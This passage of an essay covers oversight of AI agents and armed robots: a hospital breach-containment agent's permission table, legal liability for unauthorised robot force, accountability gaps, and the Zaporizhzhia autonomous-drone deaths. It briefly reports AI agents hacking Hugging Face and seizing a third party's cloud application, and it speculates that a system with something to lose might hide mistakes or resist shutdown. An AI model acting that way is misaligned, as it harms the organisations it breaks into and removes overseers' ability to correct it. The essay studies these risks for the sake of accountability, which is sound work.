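Narrower scope doesn't prevent misunderstandings. Tomašev and colleagues worry about agents that carry out any request that breaks no explicit rule, because a small error about what the person wanted can then pass down the whole chain. If each handoff preserves the meaning 95 percent of the time, five handoffs preserve it only about 77 percent. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question requests that seem technically safe but ambiguous in context. An easier precaution is to keep chains short and send the person's original instruction with every request, so that each agent can apply the delegation envelope's first test, whether the request is what the person asked for.

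### Containing a breach in a hospital

In this invented example, a hospital's security manager tells an agent at 02:00 to contain a breach, with authority until 04:00. The agent has this permission table:

| Action | Limits | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Read security logs | The hospital's own machines, no patient records | No |
| Isolate a staff laptop | One laptop, with a review after 30 minutes | No |
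| Isolate another laptop | One per approval | Yes |
| Cut the records server's outside connections | The wards keep their access, with a review after 15 minutes | No |
| Shut down the records server | Only for this breach | Yes, from the manager and the doctor on duty |
| Delete files or wipe a machine | None | Barred |
| Access an outside machine | None | Barred even with approval |

At 02:04 the agent isolates a billing clerk's laptop that is sending data to an unknown address. A technician can reconnect the laptop within a minute. At 02:10 the agent detects similar traffic from the patient-records server, which 12 wards use. It cuts the server's outside connections and asks whether to shut the server down.

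Data is no longer leaving the system, but the intruder's software may still be damaging records. Shutting the system down would protect the records but leave the wards without their medication lists. People have to choose between these harms, and the doctor needs a say because the manager may not know what the wards can do without.

Suppose neither of them answers. In the yard, the robot would stop and move out of the way. The equivalent here would be to reconnect the laptop and the server, which could let the intruder back in. Dykstra's version of this kind of agent may make quick, temporary changes but needs an operator to confirm lasting ones. That is a good rule, but someone still has to decide what happens when a temporary change expires. In this hospital, the manager has agreed in advance that the laptop and the server's connections stay cut off until someone reviews them. The agent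 takes no further steps, and the system calls the next person on the list.

At 02:15 the agent traces the traffic to a computer at a small accounting firm. It may save the logs, block the computer's address at the edge of the hospital's network, and draft a warning to the firm and the police. It may not log in to the firm's computer, even to delete the hospital's stolen files. The firm may well be another victim, and the manager can't grant access to a machine the hospital doesn't own.

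The agent can take its quickest defensive steps without waiting for anyone's approval, and asking about every log it reads would only add to approval fatigue. The shutdown does wait for a doctor, and one could object that this delay will let the attacker win, because an attacker's agents can make several requests a second. The doctor could answer faster if the hospital made the shutdown less dangerous beforehand, for instance by keeping a separate copy of the medication lists that the wards can still read.

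### How far the comparison with force holds

The law on force is useful here because it requires stronger reasons for more severe steps, and the same principle can apply to actions against a server. Each step also needs to be judged together with earlier ones, since the 2025 attackers split their work into tasks that each looked legitimate. The rule about stopping once a person is under control applies too. After the agent has isolated the laptop, the intruder can no longer reach it through the network, so wiping it would add harm and destroy evidence.

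An intruder in a network never visibly surrenders. If the malicious traffic stops, the intruder may have left or may be waiting. An agent that treats silence as surrender could reconnect systems too early, but if it waits for proof of surrender, it might never reconnect them. A person should decide when to reconnect, based on things the staff can check, such as new passwords and a rebuilt laptop.

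Attribution is also much less certain than it is for the guard in the yard, who can see who is holding the bar. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that unknown AI models had hacked it, and OpenAI didn't connect its own agents to the attack until 20 July. Those agents had also taken over an application on a third company's cloud platform to use as a base. A defender that struck back at the nearest visible machine could have hit another victim. I think this justifies banning agents from touching outside machines, even when they are highly confident, because an agent can be very sure which machine sent the traffic and still be wrong about who is responsible.

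Finally, police rules usually concern officers or dogs that are each in one place, while software can run as many copies at once. If the hospital runs 20 copies of its agent and each may isolate one laptop, a single false alarm could disconnect 20 laptops. Like the yard robots, the copies need a shared allowance. If all 20 check a shared counter at the same instant, each could read "none used" and isolate a laptop. Each copy should therefore have to reserve the allowance before acting, with only one reservation available.

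A stop order must also reach every copy. If each copy must renew its permission every 60 seconds, a copy that loses contact will stop within a minute. In that minute, 20 copies taking one action a second could take 1,200 actions, so irreversible actions still need a check immediately before they happen, as the robot's shocks do.

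## Deciding who answers for a step no one approved

Suppose an officer approves a shock against the man with the metal bar, and the police robot gets ready to deliver it. The man and the night-shift worker then cross in front of its camera. The robot confuses them and shocks the worker, who falls and breaks a wrist. Nobody approved that shock, but the worker could still bring several kinds of claim:

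| Who | Legal route | What the worker must prove | What often defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer who approved the shock | Section 1983 | The officer's own decision caused unreasonable force | The approval was reasonable, or qualified immunity |
| Operator, or an officer nearby | Section 1983, duty to intervene | They knew or had reason to know of the excessive force and could have stopped it | Too little time, or qualified immunity |
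| Police chief | Section 1983, supervision | The chief knew of a pattern of violations and did too little | No earlier incidents |
| City | Section 1983, policy or training | The city's own policy or lack of training caused the violation | Only an individual was at fault |
| Maker | State product liability law | A defect caused the injury | The department changed the settings or ignored the instructions |

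If a private company owned the robot, the worker would normally rely on ordinary tort law instead. Qualified immunity wouldn't normally protect the company, and an employer is usually liable for what its guards do on the job.

### The officer who approved the shock

The officer approved force against someone other than the worker, so the worker would have to show that the approval itself was unreasonable, for instance because the screen showed two people about to cross paths. If it showed only the man with the bar, the officer probably did nothing wrong. The officer could also argue that the worker was never seized. A federal appeals court was still dealing with that question in February 2026, when it ruled in the case of a woman whom an officer shot while firing at a suspect. The State Bar of Michigan's *Kilnapp v. City of Cleveland, OH* (2026) summarizes the case.

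Even a strong claim can fail on qualified immunity. In *Cameron*, the Des Moines police dog case, Gruender lists three ways to show that the law was clear enough: an earlier case in the same circuit with sufficiently similar facts, a robust consensus of cases elsewhere, or a general rule that applies with "obvious clarity." There are hardly any robot cases to support the first two. The third might cover a robot that keeps shocking someone who is lying still, but probably not one that mistakes one person for another.

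The appeals court in *Zorn*, the wristlock case, had thought its own precedent close enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Justices Reverse Appeals Court on Qualified Immunity for Officer* (2026). Constitutional Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Rules Police Officer Entitled to Immunity in Excessive Force Case* reports that the Supreme Court demanded a "high degree of specificity." Three justices dissented, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *No. 25-297* (2026).

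Ryan (2026) points out in *Zorn v. Linton* that the Court never decided whether the wristlock was reasonable. The Ninth Circuit (2026) also left the constitutional question open after an officer killed a man who had fired a gun and fled with a baby in his arms. According to Lexipol, which writes policies for police departments, an officer in a Houston case shot a man before finishing the words "show me your hands," and the court again decided only that no earlier case clearly prohibited the shooting.

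For robots, this could become circular. The first injured person loses because no robot case exists, and if the court doesn't decide whether the force was lawful, the second has no robot case to cite either. Judges can prevent this by ruling on the force before immunity, but they don't have to. A related criticism on SCOTUSblog is that lower courts learn from repeated summary reversals in favor of officials that ruling for officials is safer.

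### The officer who could have stopped it

Under *Cameron*, an officer can be liable for failing to intervene if they saw or had reason to know of the excessive force and had both the opportunity and the means to prevent the harm. An officer has no duty to prevent reasonable force. If the force wasn't clearly unlawful, immunity also covers the officers who stood by.

The other officers in *Cameron* weren't liable for failing to shout a warning after the dog's release, because by then it was too late to prevent the alleged wrong. In *Officers can release police dogs on violent, fleeing suspects*, Wallentine concludes that liability depends on timing as well as on how clear the violation was.

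A stop button gives the operator more power than a shout would have given those officers. If the robot is still rolling toward the wrong person, pressing stop prevents the force altogether. Suppose instead that the robot has begun giving the worker three five-second shocks in a row, and the operator needs eight seconds from the start of the first to understand what is happening. The operator couldn't have prevented the first shock, but could have cut the second short by two seconds and prevented the third. The operator's liability would then begin at about the eighth second.

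An officer's duty to intervene is less clear when the robot belongs to someone else. In *Dukeman*, the Eighth Circuit noted that none of the three Ninth Circuit cases before it addressed an officer's duty to stop another officer's dog, let alone another agency's. If a robot obeyed a stop command from any officer present, all of them would have the means to intervene, and so perhaps a duty to do so. A department might be tempted to avoid that duty by giving stop controls to fewer officers, which would be worse for the person being shocked because fewer people could stop it.

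### The chief and the city

Police chiefs aren't automatically liable for what their officers do. In *Cameron*, the plaintiff claimed that the chief had failed to train the handler. Cameron had to show that the chief had notice of a pattern of unconstitutional acts by subordinates, responded with deliberate indifference or tacit approval, and didn't take adequate remedial action, and that this caused the injury. The claim failed because Cameron couldn't show notice of a pattern.

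A new robot has no pattern of wrongful shocks, so the first victim would probably lose this claim. A pattern could appear quickly, though, because every robot with the same software may make the same mistake. Five similar wrongful shocks in a month would be hard to dismiss as unrelated accidents if the chief knew about them. The rule gives a chief some reason not to look for a pattern, so a city should require the chief to review every shock.

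Cities can't claim qualified immunity, which makes them the better defendant in the first robot case. In *Monell* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a city is liable under Section 1983 only for its own policy or custom, not simply because it employs a wrongdoer. According to the Fifth Circuit, the family in the Houston case sued the officer, the former chief and the city together.

The permission table could make a claim against a city easier to prove than usual. When a human officer uses too much force, the city can say that the officer disobeyed its rules. If the city adopted a table that lets the robot shock anyone holding a metal object, a robot that does so is following the city's rules. The worker's case is harder because the robot mistook one person for another, which no table authorizes. The worker would have to challenge the city's choice of settings, or its failure to test them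 where people stand close together.

Training claims face another obstacle in the Eighth Circuit, which held in 2007 that a city can't be deliberately indifferent to a right that the courts haven't yet clearly established. The lack of robot cases can therefore protect a city there after all, but it shouldn't protect a city whose written policy itself requires unlawful force.

### The maker

Product liability doesn't depend on anyone intending harm. The worker could argue that the robot's design was defective, that this particular robot had a manufacturing fault, or that the maker failed to warn about a known danger. A tracker that swaps the identities of two people when they cross paths is a plausible design defect, particularly if the maker could have required a fresh identity check before every shock at reasonable cost. US courts don't agree on when software counts as a product. A revised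 EU directive expressly defines software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026.

The maker's best defense may be that the department changed the robot. Suppose it arrived with a 99 percent confidence threshold and the department lowered that to 90 percent to catch more attacks. Based on the figures in the permission table, wrongful shocks would rise from about 6 to 98 per 1,000 encounters. The maker could still be at fault for allowing that setting without a warning.

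A 1988 Supreme Court decision gives makers of military equipment in the United States an extra defense. They can often avoid state-law claims over a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker disclosed the dangers it knew about. According to a November 2026 item on Constitutional Law Reporter, the Court has since limited federal preemption of state-law claims against military contractors, which may narrow this protection.

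### Commanders and states in war

A soldier or commander who orders an unlawful attack can be guilty of a war crime, but international criminal law generally requires intent tied to a specific attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, therefore doubts that prosecutors would charge a commander whose system kills unforeseeably after losing contact.

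Command responsibility is a second route, under which commanders can be criminally liable for crimes by their forces if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent, report and punish them (Miller, *Command Responsibility*). The rule applies at every level, including to senior civilian leaders.

This standard is stricter than the police chief's rule because "should have known" requires commanders to seek out information that is reasonably available to them. If a superior says a drone is reliable but the unit's own reports show otherwise, the commander can't simply rely on the assurance. If the unit had no such reports, the superior may be at fault for failing to train commanders in what the drone could do.

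Miller, a US Army lawyer, uses this doctrine to define what human control of a weapon requires. Commanders must be able to understand what the weapon can and can't do, limit at least when and where it operates, and investigate why it did something unexpected. If a satellite-guided bomb veers off course because of an unknown fault, the commander who reasonably trusted it probably broke no law. But the commander must then find out what happened, or report it to someone who can, and may be criminally liable for continuing to use the bombs without doing so.

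States answer more broadly, because the general law of state responsibility makes them responsible for what their armed forces do, even when those forces exceed their orders. Additional Protocol I adds a duty to pay compensation where the case demands it. Claimants have to show that the conduct was attributable to the state and broke one of its obligations, but they usually don't have to identify a guilty individual. A state can defeat the claim by showing that the attack was lawful, but more often the obstacle is that no court can hear the case without the state's consent.

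### The accountability gap

These routes can all fail at once. The usual argument that they will fail has four steps:

1. The person who authorized the system did not choose the harmful act.
2. The maker did not foresee it.
3. The machine chose it, but nobody can punish a machine.
4. So nobody can fairly be held responsible.

Engineers can retrain a robot or switch it off, but it has no career or freedom to lose, as DeBardeleben (2026) points out in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*. An officer deciding whether to fire knows that an investigation may follow, and that knowledge influences the decision. With a machine, the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. Giving machines something to lose could backfire, because a system that could lose its authority might hide its mistakes or resist being switched off in order to keep it.

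It is often too quick to excuse the authorizer for not choosing the act. The authorizer did choose to deploy the machine, and sometimes knew almost exactly what would follow. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut about two years ago. A Ukrainian drone maker said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Anyone who launches with that knowledge can hardly claim that the machine's action was unexpected.

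Deploying a machine carelessly is usually a lesser wrong than choosing to kill someone. If a machine picks the target, a court may convict a commander only of neglecting a duty, or convict nobody, even though a soldier who picked the same target would have faced a murder charge. This part of the responsibility gap is real in criminal law. It is much smaller for compensation, which a city, a company or a state can owe even if no individual intended the harm.

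The second step in the argument is mistaken because people can predict a rate of accidents without being able to predict a particular one. Suppose tests show that a drone mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank once in every 1,000 vehicles it examines, and a fleet of these drones examines 5,000. The maker and the commander should expect about five mistakes. They can't know which vehicles the drones will misidentify, but they can decide beforehand whether five mistakes are acceptable, and they can answer for that decision.

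The same figures weaken Miller's claim that only the first unintended action is unforeseeable, because a commander who has read the test results could have foreseen even that one. The claim also leaves open what counts as the same action. If a drone attacks a tractor in May and a bus in June, an army could call each attack the first of its kind, and could do so again after every software update. A fairer rule would treat both attacks as the same failure to tell civilian vehicles from tanks.

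Miller's model also has a gap, because command responsibility covers crimes by subordinates and a machine can't commit a crime. If no human subordinate committed one either, there may be no crime for which to hold the commander responsible. The duties to limit and investigate the weapon still matter, but prosecutors might have to charge a breach of them as the commander's own offense.

In the Lieber Institute article on map cells, Michael Carey takes a different approach, arguing that responsibility has to attach to a judgment the commander actually makes. Carey proposes recording an author, a rating, a timestamp and an expiry for every boundary on the map. After a bad strike, investigators could ask whether the staff had classified the cell correctly, whether the drone had legitimately earned its certificate, and whether the operation justified the designation. People can answer those questions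 even though there may be no useful answer to why the drone did it.

This works well when one of those choices was careless. If all of them were reasonable and someone still died, Carey's record shows who was involved but not that anyone was at fault. The state should then compensate the victims without requiring them to prove fault. Three people may also have made the choices, each relying on the other two. One of them, probably the commander who activates the cell, should therefore have a duty to check the others' work.

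DeBardeleben accepts that we already hold organizations responsible for autopilots and medical devices, but argues that liability must be reflected in controls before the machine acts, or it "arrives mainly as a postmortem fact." A city that expects to pay for the yard robot's wrongful shocks should first pay for the identity check.

### The operator who absorbs the blame

An organization can also assign responsibility unfairly by blaming whoever was closest to the controls. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that collapses to protect the passengers.

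In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. Federal investigators found that the car's software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but had never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver was at fault, but so were the people who relied mainly on one bored driver to compensate for software that couldn't recognize a pedestrian.

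Soldiers may face the same problem while being less at fault. An article on The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian commander who has 90 seconds to authorize a strike that a partner country's AI has recommended. The commander didn't build the model and can't fully audit it, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The article says published Australian doctrine doesn't yet set out what standard applies to that commander.

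An operator's blame should depend on what they could have known and prevented. If the operator had two seconds to act and a misleading label, investigators should look to whoever set the workload and designed the screen. An operator who ignored a warning despite having clear information and plenty of time does not have that excuse.

### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit a wall near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The main account, Kramer's New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), relies on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage.

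The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) all retell the same report, so they don't confirm it independently. Meduza's article also notes that the published photographs don't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three Ukrainians.

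| Statement | Basis | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The attack killed three civilians | Names or ages, photographs of the aftermath | Established |
| Two other drones recovered in the city carried Nvidia minicomputers | Reporters photographed them and Nvidia confirmed the model | Established |
| The fatal drone had no link to an operator | Ukrainian officials say it had no antenna and that its group sent no radio signals | Alleged, with physical evidence |
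| Operators chose the gas station and the drone chose its exact target, probably propane tanks | Ukrainian experts who examined the code and stored images | Alleged, partly inferred |
| Who gave the order, and with what limits | No public evidence | Unknown |

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim." But if the Ukrainian account is right, people also selected the gas station. If it was an ordinary civilian station, deliberately attacking it was already unlawful, whichever tank the drone selected. Anyone sending explosives to a gas station could also expect people to be there. The operators would have a defense if they had good reason to believe that the station was supplying the military, which the reporting doesn't settle.

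The commander's case depends more on notice. Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones in the city since May. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) quotes a Ukrainian presidential adviser as saying that AI-driven drones attacked gas stations in Kharkiv that month. Some of the test drones failed to explode. If Russian commanders had these results, they knew they were trying out an unreliable weapon in a city full of civilians. This doesn't prove what any particular commander knew, but after 6 July it would be much harder to call another crash of this kind unforeseeable.

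Russia would be responsible as a state if its forces launched the drone unlawfully, even if no one identified the operator. Compensation would be harder to collect. Russia left the European human rights convention in 2022, so the Strasbourg court can't hear a claim about events in 2026. The International Criminal Court can investigate war crimes on Ukrainian territory, but it only tries individuals. A Council of Europe register has recorded claims for damage from the war since 2024, but it doesn't pay them.

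A claim against Nvidia looks weak. The company says the minicomputer is a consumer-grade product that it doesn't sell in Russia, although resellers offer it widely. There are no reports that it malfunctioned. Whoever trained the targeting software to recognize propane tanks is closer to the equivalent of a maker. Castellanos-Jankiewicz complains that a draft text by government experts on autonomous weapons assigns no responsibility to technology companies.

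### The record an investigation needs

Ukrainian investigators could examine the terrain images and code only because nobody had encrypted the drone's computer. Investigators shouldn't have to depend on luck. For the wrongful shock in the yard, they would need five things:

| Field | Illustrative entry | Question of fault it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization text | "One shock, against the man with the metal bar, within ten seconds" | Did the officer approve force against the worker? |
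| Permission state over time | Shock allowed from 22:14:02, still allowed at 22:14:06 | Did the permission end when the target changed? |
| Evidence at each escalation | Camera images, identity confidence of 71 percent at 22:14:05 | Should the robot have known that it might have the wrong person? |
| Requests and answers | Asked at 22:13:54, approved after eight seconds, with the screen as the officer saw it | Did the officer have a real chance to notice the problem? |
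| Software version and settings | Version 4.2, installed that morning, identity check switched off by the department | Did the fault come from the maker or from a later change? |

In this record, the officer approved a shock against the right man after an eight-second look. The robot kept the permission even though its confidence in the target's identity had fallen well below the required 99 percent, and the department had switched off the check that should have stopped it. Most of the fault seems to lie with the department. The maker would have much more to explain if the check had been on and failed, as would the officer if the screen had warned that two people were crossing paths.

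A missing field can shift the blame. The department could say that the robot malfunctioned if the settings were missing, or that the officer approved the shock if the saved screen were missing, which is true but misleading. The Cove's article proposes that a unit's review of an AI-recommended strike should name the model, its confidence, the checks people made and any doubts about the training data. That would cover much of the third and fifth fields, but investigators also need the permission state to determine whether someone made a bad decision or the gate failed.

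Even a full record may not explain why the model confused two people. Miller thinks that a commander who can't find out why a weapon acted as it did must restrict it heavily or stop using it. Investigators can still run the same software version on the saved images to see how often it makes the mistake. If it confuses the two people in nine of ten runs, testing should probably have revealed the problem. If it does so once in 1,000 runs, investigators would do better to ask why one confused image was enough to cause a shock.

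The department and the maker may both be at fault, so neither should be able to alter the record. The robot can immediately send each log entry to an independent store. A jammed drone can't do that, and it may destroy its own log when it explodes, so its commander should file the authorization text, the software version and the planned permissions before launch. Then only the in-flight evidence can be lost.
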